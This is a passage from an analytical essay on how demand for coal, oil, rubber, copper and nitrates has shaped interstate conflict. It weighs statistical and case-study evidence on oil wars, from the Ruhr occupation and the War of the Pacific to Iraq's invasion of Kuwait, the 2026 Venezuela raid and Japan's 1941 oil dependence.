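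The choice was hardest for Britain, which had the world's best steam coal and almost no oil. In 1912 it ordered fast battleships that burned only oil, and in 1914 the government bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which had wells in present-day Iran. Britain gave up a secure fuel for one that had to come thousands of miles by sea because the risk of slower ships seemed worse. Meanwhile, a memorandum to the US Navy secretary, cited by Ediger and Bowlus, suggested using American control of oil exports to slow possible enemies' adoption of oil engines.

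Ediger and Bowlus also argue that government efforts to secure oil for navies brought large new supplies to market and lowered prices, which helped oil replace coal throughout the economy. This is more doubtful for the United States, where private drillers and millions of new motorists would probably have expanded the industry anyway. They leave out France, Italy, Japan and Russia, so it is unclear how general the pattern was. The narrower claim about fleets is well supported, and it matters for later conflicts because the rivalry made these navies dependent on oil, which none of them had been in 1898.

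### The occupation of the Ruhr

Coal remained the main industrial fuel for decades after navies began to abandon it. The clearest case of a government using force over coal between the world wars was the occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield and centre of heavy industry.

The First World War wrecked many of the coal mines in northern France. The peace treaty of 1919 returned Lorraine to France, with its iron ore and steelworks, but the steelworks depended on coke that German firms made from Ruhr coal. The treaty therefore required Germany to deliver coal to France and its allies as part of its reparations for war damage. In 1922 Germany delivered about 15 percent less coal than it owed. In January 1923 the reparations commission declared Germany in default, against the vote of the British delegate, and French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr.

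The German government told miners, officials and railwaymen not to cooperate. It printed money to support them, which turned high inflation into hyperinflation. Coal shipments to France collapsed at first. More than a hundred Germans died during the occupation, including thirteen workers whom French soldiers shot at the Krupp works in Essen. Germany ended its resistance in September, and in November the mine owners agreed to resume deliveries. A new international agreement on reparations followed in 1924, and the last occupying troops left the Ruhr in 1925.

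France could have bought coke from German firms without conquering the Ruhr, but it did not want to pay for coal that Germany already owed it. It also doubted that Germany would ever honour its promises without pressure. This was a commitment problem, and holding the mines was a way to make those promises enforceable. Historians disagree about how far the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, also wanted to weaken Germany or detach the Rhineland from it.

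The occupation of the Ruhr did not lead to war, largely because the peace treaty had limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and it could not fight one. The occupation therefore shows that a much stronger state may use force to collect an input from a weaker one, but it doesn't show that coal made war between equals more likely. France still wanted secure access to Ruhr coal after 1945, and obtained it through a 1951 treaty that placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority.

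### Inputs for electricity: some fought over, most bought

Electrification created demand for different materials. Copper carried the current in wires, motors and generators. Rubber insulated wiring, though tyres soon used much more of it. Gutta-percha, the hardened sap of certain trees in Southeast Asia, insulated undersea telegraph cables.

No dataset on minerals is comparable to the one for oil, so nobody can calculate whether pairs of countries with a copper deposit or a rubber forest fought more often than pairs without one. The evidence comes from individual cases, which probably exaggerate the role of force because historians write more about conflicts over materials than about years of uneventful purchases.

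The table compares the electrical inputs with nitrates, which industrial countries sought in the same decades for fertiliser and explosives. It includes nitrates because states fought a full interstate war over them.

| Input | Main uses before 1914 | How industrial countries obtained it | Fighting between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Wire, motors, generators | Mines at home, purchase, investment in foreign mines | None of note |
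| Rubber | Tyres, footwear, insulation | Purchase, colonial extraction, later plantations | Acre, 1899–1903, below the threshold for war |
| Gutta-percha | Undersea cables | Purchase, mostly through Singapore | None of note |
| Nitrates | Fertiliser, explosives | Purchase from Peru, Bolivia and later Chile | War of the Pacific, 1879–83 |

The War of the Pacific began with a dispute over a nitrate tax. Chilean firms mined nitrates in Bolivia's coastal province in the Atacama Desert. In an 1874 treaty, Chile gave up its claims to part of the desert in return for Bolivia's promise not to raise taxes on Chilean companies for 25 years, but in 1878 Bolivia imposed a new tax on nitrate exports. When the main company refused to pay, the government prepared to auction its property. In February 1879, on the day set for the sale, Chilean troops landed at the port of Antofagasta. Peru, which had a secret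 alliance with Bolivia and nitrate fields of its own, would not promise to stay neutral, and Chile declared war on both countries in April.

More than 10,000 soldiers died in the War of the Pacific. Chile won the nitrate fields of Peru and Bolivia, and Bolivia lost its coast. Nitrates were a large part of the prize, but the dispute over Bolivia's tax on a Chilean nitrate company was small enough to settle with money. Settlement failed partly because Bolivia had just broken the previous agreement and partly because Peru was its ally. If the nitrates had been in a province with a clear border and no Chilean companies, the same world demand for fertiliser would probably not have led to war.

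The conflict over Acre shared several of these features. Acre was a remote part of the Amazon basin that Brazil had recognised as Bolivian in 1867, but most of the people who tapped its rubber trees were Brazilian migrants. In 1899 Bolivia set up a customs post to tax the trade. The settlers rebelled, and a Spanish adventurer, Luis Gálvez, declared an independent republic with support from the neighbouring Brazilian state of Amazonas. Brazil's national government at first sent forces to end the revolt and returned the territory to Bolivia.

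Unable to control Acre from the far side of the Andes, Bolivia leased the territory in 1901 to a syndicate of American and British investors, which could collect taxes and keep armed forces there. The lease made Brazil's leaders fear a foreign colony in the Amazon. A second revolt, led by the Brazilian soldier José Plácido de Castro, defeated the Bolivian garrison in January 1903. Bolivia's president set out with troops, and Brazil sent its own. The two governments agreed on a truce before their armies fought a major battle.

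In the Treaty of Petrópolis, signed in November 1903, Brazil took Acre and paid Bolivia £2 million. It also gave up some small areas of land and promised to build a railway past the rapids on the Madeira River, to give Bolivia an outlet for its exports. Brazil had already paid the investors to give up their lease. Force decided who controlled the rubber, but payment stopped the conflict from growing. The fighting killed too few soldiers to count as an interstate war, and for most of the conflict one side was made up of settlers rather than a national army.

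Acre's value did not last. British botanists had obtained Brazilian rubber seeds in 1876, and by 1913 plantations in Asia produced more rubber than all the world's wild trees. Prices fell, and the promised railway opened in 1912 just as the trade it served was collapsing. Chile's nitrates also lost value after German chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. A government that fights for an input can find, within a few decades, that others have developed another source or a substitute.

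Copper was more important than rubber to electricity, yet it caused less trouble between states. One reason is that the United States, the leading industrial economy, mined more than half of the world's copper in the years before 1914. Germany, which built much of Europe's electrical equipment, bought most of its copper from American producers. When ores in the United States became poorer, American companies invested abroad. In Chile, the engineer William Braden began developing the El Teniente mine in 1904, and the Guggenheim family's firm opened Chuquicamata, one of the largest copper mines ever, in 1915.

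American ownership of copper mines gave the United States a stake in Chilean politics. When Chile nationalised the mines in 1971, President Nixon's government was already trying to undermine the socialist president, Salvador Allende. It cut off credit and supported his opponents but did not send an army. Copper was one motive among several, since the United States had opposed Allende before he took office, largely because of the Cold War.

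Katanga, in the south of the Congo, was a more violent case. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company with Belgian and British capital, developed the copper mines there from 1906, but investors could obtain a concession only because King Leopold II of Belgium had already taken the country. In 1891 he sent an expedition to Katanga ahead of Cecil Rhodes's British company. The local ruler, Msiri, refused to submit, and one of Leopold's officers shot him dead. Elsewhere in the Congo, Leopold's regime forced villagers to collect wild rubber by taking hostages and killing those who resisted. European states could buy the Congo's copper and rubber from one another peacefully, but Leopold had taken the country and its rubber from the Congolese by force.

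Before plastics, gutta-percha insulated deep-sea cables better than any other material, and the trees that produced it grew only in the Malay Peninsula, Sumatra, Borneo and nearby areas. Collectors usually felled a tree to get less than a kilogram of sap, so supplies ran down quickly as cables spread, and few states had an interest in seizing forests that would soon be bare. British firms made and laid most of the world's cables, and by the 1890s French and German officials worried about depending on them for messages in wartime. France and Germany responded by building their own cables and cable factories. Dutch planters in Java grew the trees on plantations and extracted gutta-percha from the leaves, which left the trees standing.

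Rubber later caused a trade dispute between Britain and the United States. In 1922 the British government restricted exports from Malaya and Ceylon to rescue planters from low prices. The United States used about 70 percent of the world's rubber, and Herbert Hoover, its commerce secretary, campaigned angrily against the scheme as the price rose above a dollar a pound in 1925. American companies recycled more rubber and started plantations, Firestone in Liberia and Ford in Brazil. Dutch growers, who had not joined the scheme, expanded their output, and Britain abandoned the restrictions in 1928. The dispute stayed a commercial one partly because the two countries were on good terms and because Britain wanted to raise the price, not to leave Americans without rubber.

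### The complaint of the "have-not" powers

In the 1930s, Germany, Italy and Japan argued that they could no longer rely on buying raw materials peacefully. They called themselves "have-nots" in a world where Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled most of the land and raw materials. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, partly because army officers wanted its coal, iron and farmland to prepare for a long war. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Hjalmar Schacht, Germany's economics minister, demanded the return of the colonies it had lost in 1919, arguing that Germany needed places where it could produce raw materials and pay for them in its own currency.

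The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, took up the complaint in September 1935 and proposed an international inquiry into access to colonial raw materials. The League of Nations appointed a committee, which reported in 1937. Germany and Italy did not take part.

The committee found that colonies produced only about 3 percent of the world's commercially important raw materials. Rubber was the main one that came almost entirely from colonies. Most coal, iron, copper and cotton came from independent countries, which were usually eager to sell. The biggest obstacle for buyers was a shortage of foreign currency. World trade had collapsed in the Depression, tariffs made it harder for countries such as Japan to earn foreign currency from exports, and Germany had put strict controls on foreign exchange while spending heavily on rearmament.

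This was a strong answer to the claim that the have-nots needed colonies in order to buy materials. Schacht was partly right that a colony using German money would have saved foreign currency, but it could not have supplied much of what Germany lacked. The committee had a weaker answer to the fear of being cut off in wartime. In the First World War the British blockade had cut off most of Germany's overseas imports, including the American copper its electrical industry depended on, and Germany had melted down church bells and kitchen pots to replace the copper. In November 1935 members of the League banned exports of rubber, tin, aluminium and several other metals to Italy for attacking Ethiopia. An Italian official could reasonably conclude that open markets would close just when his country most needed them.

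The sanctions were a response to Italian aggression, however, and a government that did not plan to attack its neighbours had much less reason to fear them. In a 1936 memorandum, Hitler ordered the economy and the army to be ready for war within four years. He wanted synthetic rubber and other substitutes regardless of cost, but only as a temporary measure, and looked to conquest for a lasting supply of food and raw materials. Germany's shortages were therefore partly a result of preparing for war, and easier access to colonial rubber and tin would not have removed his aim. Japan's leaders also wanted supplies that no other power could interrupt, and this had its gravest consequences in their 1941 decision to go to war, when the supply at stake was oil.

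## Fighting to seize oil fields

Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, compared the distance of oil fields from borders with records of conflict between neighbouring countries since 1945. They found that conflict was much more common when there was oil near a border. The political scientist Emily Meierding, in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), examined individual conflicts, looking at what leaders wanted and what they had tried before fighting. She concluded that countries do not launch major wars to acquire oil. The two findings are less contradictory than they sound, though some disagreement remains.

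### A game with a movable border

Caselli and his co-authors start from a game between two neighbouring countries, A and B. Each decides whether to attack, and war follows if either does. The war moves the border by an unpredictable distance, so an oil field on one side may end up on the other. A expects to gain oil worth *x* from a war, and B expects to lose the same amount.

Each government also has reasons for or against fighting that have nothing to do with oil, such as the lives that would be lost and the money spent, old grievances, or the popularity a war might bring at home. Leaving oil aside, the net benefit of fighting is negative for most governments in most years, but it varies, so the model treats it as a random draw. Let *H*(*y*) be the probability that a government's draw is below *y*. A stays at peace if its draw plus *x* is below zero, which has probability *H*(−*x*). B stays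 at peace if its draw minus *x* is below zero, which has probability *H*(*x*). Peace requires both to hold back, so if the draws are independent, its probability is *H*(*x*)*H*(−*x*).

Suppose the draws follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. With no oil at stake, each government has a 2.3 percent chance of wanting to fight, and the chance of conflict is 4.5 percent. If *x* is 1, A's chance of wanting to fight rises to 15.9 percent while B's falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance of conflict is 16 percent. B was already unlikely to attack, so its added caution reduces the risk by much less than A's temptation increases it.

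This result holds whenever the logarithm of *H* is a concave function, as it is for the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. Then log *H*(*x*) + log *H*(−*x*) never exceeds 2 log *H*(0), so peace is most likely when *x* is zero and becomes less likely as the prize grows more unequal.

Distance matters because a war is more likely to move the border a little than a lot. Suppose a field is worth 2 in the same units, and a war is equally likely to move the border in either direction, with a standard deviation of 100 kilometres. A field at the border then has a 50 percent chance of changing hands, and one 200 kilometres inside B has a 2.3 percent chance. The table gives the resulting chance of conflict for several arrangements.

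| Where the oil is | Expected prize (*x*) | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No oil in either country | 0 | 4.5% |
| In B, at the border | 1 | 16.0% |
| In B, 100 km from the border | 0.32 | 5.6% |
| In B, 200 km from the border | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| In both, each field at the border | 0 | 4.5% |
| In both, B's at the border and A's 100 km away | 0.68 | 9.7% |

When both countries have equal fields at equal distances, each can expect to lose as much oil as it gains, so the oil gives neither a reason to attack. If one field is more exposed than the other, the country with the safer field has more to gain from a war.

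The game leaves out bargaining. In the example with *x* equal to 1, B could pay A 1 for keeping the peace. The payment would cancel A's extra gain from war and B's extra gain from peace, and the chance of conflict would fall back to 4.5 percent. The model therefore describes when governments will be tempted to fight over oil, but it does not explain why they fail to settle, which was Fearon's question. An oil field may be harder to bargain over than most prizes because its income can pay for weapons.

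### Oil near borders since 1945

The results for neighbouring countries fit the game well. Compared with pairs without oil, conflict was more than three times as likely when one country had oil very near the border, but not significantly more likely when that oil was very far from the border. When both countries had oil, the risk was higher the more their fields differed in distance from the border.

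The risk of conflict is high when the oil is near the border and disappears when it is far away, which suggests that the conflict has something to do with the possibility of the oil changing hands. If oil were linked to conflict only because oil income pays for armies, or because foreign powers take an interest in countries that produce it, the location of the wells within the country would not matter.

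Oil may have influenced where governments drew borders, however, which could distort the comparison. A country that won a war might have pushed its border just past an oil field, and the two countries might still be enemies because of that war. Caselli and colleagues also tested borders whose position oil was unlikely to have influenced, and nearby oil still predicted conflict.

The bigger limitation is that the study's measure of conflict includes militarised disputes below the level of war, so a threefold rise in it doesn't imply a threefold rise in wars. The study also covers only neighbours, so it provides no evidence on whether a distant great power is more likely to attack a country that has oil.

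In April 2012 South Sudan's army captured Heglig, a field close to the disputed border that supplied about half of Sudan's remaining oil. The fighting damaged the installations and stopped production. The African Union and the United Nations demanded a withdrawal, and South Sudan's troops left after about ten days. The two governments went back to arguing over the border and how much South Sudan should pay to use Sudan's pipelines.

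### Meierding's count

Meierding examined almost a century of conflicts, starting from about 1912, when she thinks oil first became valuable enough to fight over. She sorts them by the part that oil played:

| Category | Meaning | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | A major war launched mainly to acquire oil fields | None |
| Oil gambit | An invasion to obtain oil by a state that believes its survival is at stake | One: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 |
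| Oil campaign | An attack on oil fields during a war that began for other reasons | A few, including German and Japanese campaigns in the Second World War |
| Oil spat | A minor clash over oil or gas territory | Fewer than twenty |
| Red herring | Fighting in oil-producing territory for other reasons | Most of the rest |

In the book's conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she adds that oil was never the only motive, even in the conflicts where it mattered. She also points out that countries refrained from classic oil wars both when oil cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145. If the value of oil determined whether countries fought over it, one would expect to see some effect across such a wide range of prices.

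Spats are less sensitive to such calculations because governments commit little to them. A government that sends patrol boats to harass a rival's drilling ship can please voters and annoy an old enemy even if it gains no oil. Meierding therefore expects rivals such as China and Japan to keep having spats. High prices make the oil more attractive, while low prices leave the governments of producing countries with unhappy citizens to distract. As an example of distraction, she cites Nicolás Maduro, who as Venezuela's president denounced ExxonMobil's work on new oil fields off neighbouring Guyana while Venezuela's economy was collapsing. By her account, no spat has escalated into a serious war.

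Meierding gives four reasons for the lack of classic oil wars, which she restates briefly in *Explaining Trump’s Oil Grab* (2026), an article for the website Lawfare:

- Invasion costs: fighting can wreck the wells, pipelines and refineries that the attacker wants.
- Occupation costs: local people may attack the occupiers or sabotage the oil industry.
- International costs: other governments may respond with condemnation, sanctions or an army.
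- Investment costs: oil companies are reluctant to put money into territory when nobody knows who will govern it in ten years.

Each of these reduces the value of a captured field. Oil has also usually been for sale, although the world wars interrupted the trade. As more countries have begun to produce oil, governments have found it harder to claim that they had no choice but to seize it.

### Iraq and Kuwait, 1990

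When its eight-year war with Iran ended in 1988, Iraq had huge debts, many of them to Kuwait and other Gulf states. It depended on oil for nearly all its export income, and the price fell by roughly a third in the first half of 1990, partly because Kuwait was producing more than its agreed quota. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, demanded that Kuwait cut production, cancel the debts and pay for oil that he accused it of taking from the Rumaila field, which runs under their border. Talks failed on 1 August. Iraq invaded the next day and soon declared Kuwait part of its territory.

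Meierding calls Iraq's invasion of Kuwait an oil gambit rather than a classic oil war because Saddam believed the United States was determined to overthrow him and saw Kuwait's oil as a way to survive. She thinks a government will try something similar only if it sees a threat to its existence that captured oil would help it resist, has a weaker oil-producing neighbour, and has run out of other ways to increase its oil or revenue. Each condition is unusual, so all three rarely occur together.

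Iraq's occupation of Kuwait went much as one would expect from the four obstacles. Within a week of the invasion, the United Nations banned trade with Iraq, so Iraq could not sell the oil it had captured or most of its own. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, and the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti wells. Iraq could not resume substantial legal exports until late 1996.

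Whether this case supports Meierding's general claim depends partly on definitions. Saddam's ultimate aim may have been to survive, but the invasion was a way to get oil wealth, and Kuwait would have been a much less useful target without it. One could therefore reasonably say that oil caused the war. Moving the invasion into the top row of the table would raise the number of classic oil wars from none to one, which is still very few for a century in which the world's armies and economies came to depend on oil. The case also fits the pattern that Caselli and colleagues found, since Kuwait is so small that all of its oil is near the border.

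### The Chaco War

The Chaco War of 1932–35, between Bolivia and Paraguay, killed nearly 100,000 people and has a reputation as a war for oil. Both countries claimed the Chaco, a hot and thinly populated plain. The American company Standard Oil had found oil in the Andean foothills at its western edge, inside Bolivia. According to the popular account, Standard Oil pushed Bolivia into the war to gain more fields, while its rival Royal Dutch Shell backed Paraguay.

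Meierding rejects this account and thinks many of the people who spread it knew it was false. Huey Long, a US senator from Louisiana, used it to attack Standard Oil. The Bolivian and Paraguayan governments each used it to win foreign sympathy. Opponents of Bolivia's president, Daniel Salamanca, used it to discredit him. Ordinary Bolivians eventually believed it, she suggests, because it gave some meaning to a catastrophe that otherwise seemed senseless.

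Bolivia had reasons besides oil to want the Chaco. It had looked for another route to the sea since losing its coast to Chile in the War of the Pacific, and a port on the Paraguay River would have given it one. National pride also mattered in Bolivia and Paraguay, poor countries that had both lost large territories to their neighbours. Nobody had found oil in the part of the Chaco where most of the fighting took place.

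Oil still had some influence on the war. Meierding herself lists among the causes Bolivia's wish for a secure route to export oil from the foothills to buyers overseas. Paraguayan troops also came close to the Bolivian fields in the last months of the war. The final treaty, in 1938, gave Paraguay most of the Chaco but left Bolivia the foothills and their oil. Bolivia had confiscated Standard Oil's property the year before, which suggests it had not fought the war on the company's behalf.

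### How far the two findings agree

Oil could raise the risk of war many times over without producing many wars. In the example with the normal distribution, suppose that a full war does much more harm than a border clash, so that the average net benefit of fighting is −4 instead of −2. The yearly chance of war is then about 0.006 percent with no oil at stake and 0.14 percent with a prize of 1. The oil makes war roughly twenty times as likely, but the two countries could still expect about 740 years between wars. The obstacles Meierding describes also make the prize smaller, because a burning field that no company will repair isn't worth much. If they halve the prize, the expected time between wars rises to over 4,000 years.

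These obstacles largely don't apply to spats. A government can send a patrol into a disputed border area or offshore zone without occupying a city, and other states seldom impose sanctions in response. Oil near a border should therefore be linked mostly to small confrontations, which make up most of the disputes Caselli and colleagues counted.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on how often oil causes those small confrontations. If nearby oil makes conflict three times as likely, then two-thirds of the conflicts in the affected pairs would not have happened without it. Meierding attributes most fighting in oil-producing territory to other causes and finds fewer than twenty spats. Part of the difference may arise because few countries have oil right at a border. Oil may also turn some disputes that are mainly about something else into conflicts. A statistical model would pick up that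 effect, but a study of leaders' main motives might not.

Both methods could also be biased in predictable directions. Meierding argues that correlation alone can't show whether countries fought for oil or merely fought where there was some. This is a fair criticism of most statistical work, although the effect of distance partly answers it. Oil development could also lead to disputes even if neither country planned to seize the oil. It brings roads, workers and police to remote areas, where neighbouring countries that had never cared exactly where the border ran may start to quarrel about it.

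A search for oil motives in what leaders said and wrote will probably miss some. Meierding herself notes that admitting to wanting another country's oil invites foreign condemnation, so leaders have reason to talk about history or security instead. A large war for oil would be hard to hide, though, because planning it would involve thousands of people and leave many records. Meierding's claim about major wars is therefore more secure than her low count of spats, and the statistics on border oil are strongest as evidence about minor disputes.

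### Why empires took gold and spices

Meierding accepts that European powers conquered territory between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries partly for gold, spices, salt and iron. She explains the absence of similar conquests for oil partly by timing. By 1912 nationalism had spread widely enough that local people were likely to resist foreign rule, and governments were beginning to regard conquest and plunder as illegitimate.

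Oil is harder for a conqueror to exploit than gold or spices, which could be carried away. An oil field is of little use without expensive wells, pipelines and ports, which are easy to damage and usually take foreign capital to build. By the early twentieth century, industrial countries had also become better at inventing substitutes, and they could buy what they lacked through world trade.

Conflicts over other inputs mostly fit the argument about timing. The War of the Pacific and Leopold's conquest of the Congo came before 1912, and the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 met the kind of mass resistance that Meierding describes. But Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 partly for its coal and iron, so the change was far from complete.

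The two parts of Meierding's explanation have different implications for materials other than oil. If timing matters more, conquest for any input should be rare now. If the industry matters more, the risk of conquest depends on how easily an invader could keep production going, and would be higher for a simple open mine than for a chip factory. Meierding leans towards the first view when she suggests that states may be just as reluctant to fight for other resources. As evidence, she cites the geographer Aaron Wolf, who found seven minor armed clashes over water between 1918 and 1994 and no wars.

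### Could belief in oil wars cause one?

In the chapter *Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding argues that two much older stories make the idea of oil wars easy to believe. One is about need. She names it after the *Mad Max* films, in which survivors of a collapsed civilisation fight over petrol, and traces it to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow food. The other is about greed, and she names it after El Dorado, the legendary city of gold that Spanish conquerors hoped to find. If greed doesn't seem to fit a war, need often will, so some version of the oil explanation is nearly always available.

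Politicians have reasons to encourage such beliefs. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced that "the era of the resource war has arrived". The same year the scholar Michael Klare argued that the US Navy had found a justification for unlimited expansion in imported raw materials. Two decades later Klare published *Resource Wars*, one of the best-known books predicting such conflicts.

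Meierding worries most that the belief in oil wars could eventually become self-fulfilling. A government that expects others to grab oil may try to secure its own supply by restricting exports, making exclusive deals or putting warships along trade routes. Other governments then find oil harder to buy and trust their rivals less, so they do the same. If this went far enough, a country might be able to get oil only by fighting for it. She is warning about the future, and has no case of a classic oil war that began this way.

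Her policy advice is less convincing. She argues that the United States does not need its military presence in the Persian Gulf to prevent oil conquest, because other states are not trying to conquer oil fields. She also thinks the presence strengthened Saddam's belief that Washington wanted to remove him. But one of her four obstacles to conquest is the likelihood that outsiders will punish an invader, and in 1991 the United States did most of the punishing. The American presence may therefore be part of the reason other states do not try to seize oil fields.

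### Venezuela, 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured President Maduro and his wife, and flew them to the United States. The Wikipedia article *2026 United States intervention in Venezuela* lists the dead as 23 or 47 Venezuelan military personnel, 32 Cubans and two civilians. Even with the higher figure, the total is 81 deaths, far below the threshold for an interstate war.

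President Trump openly said that oil was a reason for the raid. Weeks earlier, he had told reporters that Venezuela had thrown out American oil companies and that "we want it back" (DePetris, 2026, *U.S. gets Venezuela’s oil. Venezuelans don’t get democracy*). Successive American administrations had already used oil to put pressure on Maduro, with sanctions from 2019 and then a partial blockade of tankers shortly before the raid (Bloomberg, 2026, *How Venezuelan Oil Factored Into US Seizure of Maduro*).

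Meierding thinks her four obstacles shaped how the United States carried out the raid. It struck few sites and did not damage the oil industry, which kept invasion costs low. It kept its forces offshore, which left local opponents few targets. Many countries objected, including France, China and Brazil, but none was going to fight the United States, and only China could have imposed serious economic costs. She thinks China's interests in Venezuela were too small for it to risk a worse trade war.

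In her view, the administration misjudged how hard it would be to attract investment. Venezuela was producing fewer than a million barrels a day, down from more than three million twenty years before, and restoring that output would cost an estimated $100 billion over a decade. Oil prices were low, and ExxonMobil's chief executive pointed out that Venezuela had already expropriated the company twice. A Venezuelan government would have to offer very generous terms to attract that much money, but Venezuelans regard oil income as their birthright, and such terms could provoke the unrest that investors fear.

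Other analysts also doubted that the United States wanted the oil for its own use. Zhao, in *美国军事介入的石油动机* ("The oil motives of American military intervention"), observes that the United States does not need Venezuelan oil, while Venezuela depends heavily on it. In this view, control of the oil gives Washington leverage over Venezuela, rewards American oil interests and might help the Republican Party in the 2026 midterm elections by lowering prices. Vinke (2026), in *Trump’s Senseless Energy Battle*, sees an attempt to dominate world energy and restore an American sphere of influence in Latin America. An article in Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, calls the economic motives contradictory.

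The United States also had motives unrelated to oil. Prosecutors charged Maduro with helping drug cartels send thousands of tons of cocaine to the United States, according to *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Meierding lists other motives, including putting pressure on Cuba, reducing immigration and demonstrating American power. She suspects that Venezuela will be an outlier because no other target would serve so many aims at once and the United States would meet stronger international resistance elsewhere.

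Maduro's offer is a reason to doubt that access to oil alone explains the raid. In an interview on New Year's Day, he said he was prepared for serious negotiations on opening the oil industry to American investment (O’Neill, 2026, *Trump Got Venezuela’s Oil. Venezuelans Are Still Waiting for Democracy*). American forces captured him two days later. In terms of Fearon's model, a peaceful bargain over oil seems to have been possible. Washington either did not trust Maduro to keep such a bargain, which would not be surprising given the earlier expropriations, or wanted something he could not offer, such as his own removal.

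The United States had considerable control over Venezuela's oil trade within weeks of the raid. American forces seized three more tankers in the first week, and Trump sought 30 to 50 million barrels, according to *US seizes more tankers, courts oil companies as post-Maduro Venezuela takes shape* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026). The first payment for the oil, $500 million, went into an account in Qatar that the US government supervised. About two-thirds of it later went back to banks in Venezuela, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). On 29 January the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, signed a law that let private companies control the production and sale of oil, and the United States lifted its sanctions on the trade. *2026 United States intervention in Venezuela* puts sales at over $1 billion by the time the US energy secretary visited in February.

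A larger agreement, which Trump called the biggest oil deal in history, followed on 28 August. Khalid (2026), in *Washington's Venezuela Model Is Regime Change with an Invoice*, reports that it runs for 25 years and covers about a fifth of Venezuela's reserves. Brown, Davis and Rotella (2026) reviewed the text for the news organisation ProPublica in *The Secret Terms of Trump’s Venezuelan Oil Deal*. The US government is taking 35 percent of North American Blue Energy Partners, the firm of the Venezuelan businessman Alejandro Betancourt, who has faced money-laundering investigations in three countries. The US secretaries of state and defence signed the agreement, and its terms are meant to stop future leaders of either country from dismantling the enterprise.

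These events are evidence against part of Meierding's argument. In January she wrote that an outside power could no longer fully control another country's oil, as it could have in 1926. The United States has not governed Venezuela or moved a border, and a Venezuelan government signed the new laws. But after using force, the United States directed where the money from oil sales went and obtained long-term rights on favourable terms, with little loss to itself. A much stronger state may therefore be able to avoid most of the obstacles by replacing the leader and bargaining with the successor. Few countries could do that, and none could easily do it to a rival with nuclear weapons or a strong army.

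Her prediction about investment has held up better so far. Early in the year, CFR's *Oil Power and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela* noted that it was unclear whether American companies would risk returning, even under heavy pressure from the White House. *Venezuela's Complicated U.S. Oil Deal* (Americas Quarterly, 2026) judged that the August agreement lacked the depth to transform a neglected industry. Brown and colleagues found that the new enterprise could take many years to produce enough oil to matter statistically to the United States.

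## Fear of being cut off, and other routes from oil to war

Buying oil is cheaper than conquering it only while somebody is willing to sell. A state that expects to lose its supply has to choose between fighting now, while it still has fuel, and doing whatever it can after the fuel runs out. The reasoning about declining states also applies here, but the decline comes from a supplier's decision rather than a rival's growth.

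The inequality used earlier for power transitions also applies here, with the same cost of war (0.05) and the same weight on the following year (0.9). Suppose a state has enough oil for two years and cannot fight without it, and its chance of winning falls evenly to zero over that time. If its chance is 30 percent today, it loses 15 percentage points a year, well above the threshold of about 8 points at which war becomes worthwhile. At 20 percent, it loses 10 points a year against a threshold of a little over 9, so fighting is only just the better choice. At 10 percent, it does better to give way, however fast its stocks run down. Being cut off from oil can therefore lead a state to start a war that it will probably lose, but not one that it is almost certain to lose.

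A deal should be easier to reach after an oil cutoff than in an ordinary power transition, because the supplier can halt the buyer's decline at any time by selling again. But the buyer may fear another cutoff, and the supplier may fear that the buyer will use the oil for its next military campaign.

Most theories of preventive war predict that the leading power will attack a rising one, but in 1941 Japan, the rising power, attacked first. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* explains this with a model in which a state that depends on strategic imports attacks first because its rival could blockade it.

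### Japan's dependence on American oil

Japanese army officers had worried about blockade since the First World War. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) describes how Kanji Ishihara, who had studied Germany's defeat while living there, concluded that Japan could win a long war only if it controlled the resources of mainland Asia. He helped plan the seizure of Manchuria in 1931. Full-scale war with China followed in 1937 and gave Japan iron ore and coking coal, but the campaign for self-sufficiency used more and more oil, which the conquered land could not supply.

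Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, according to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009). In 1940 the United States supplied 76.7 percent of these imports and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, supplied 14.6 percent. The Indies produced only 3 percent of the world's oil that year, compared with 63 percent for the United States, but no other convenient producer could meet Japan's needs.

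Western governments were slow to use this advantage. British studies in 1932 and 1937 concluded that sanctions would achieve little without the United States, and the second found that even with American help, sanctions would take a year or two to work. President Franklin Roosevelt considered stopping oil sales in December 1937, after Japanese aircraft sank an American gunboat, but feared an armed response. The United States restricted exports of other goods first.

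| Date | Japan's actions | Restrictions on trade with Japan |
|---|---|---|
| June 1938 | Bombing of Chinese cities | American "moral embargo" on aircraft weapons and parts |
| July 1939 | Continuing war in China | Notice that the 1911 trade treaty will end in January 1940 |
| July 1940 | Pressure on French and Dutch colonies after Germany's victories in Europe | American licences required for aviation fuel and the best scrap metal |
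| September–October 1940 | Occupation of northern Indochina; pact with Germany and Italy | Ban on all iron and steel scrap |
| Early 1941 | Demands for more oil from the Dutch East Indies | Controls on copper, brass, zinc, nickel and potash |
| July–August 1941 | Occupation of southern Indochina | American, British and Dutch freeze on Japanese assets; no more American oil |

Okazaki and Okubo call this a self-reinforcing cycle. Each advance brought new restrictions, and these strengthened the officers who wanted to seize Southeast Asia so that nobody could restrict Japan again.

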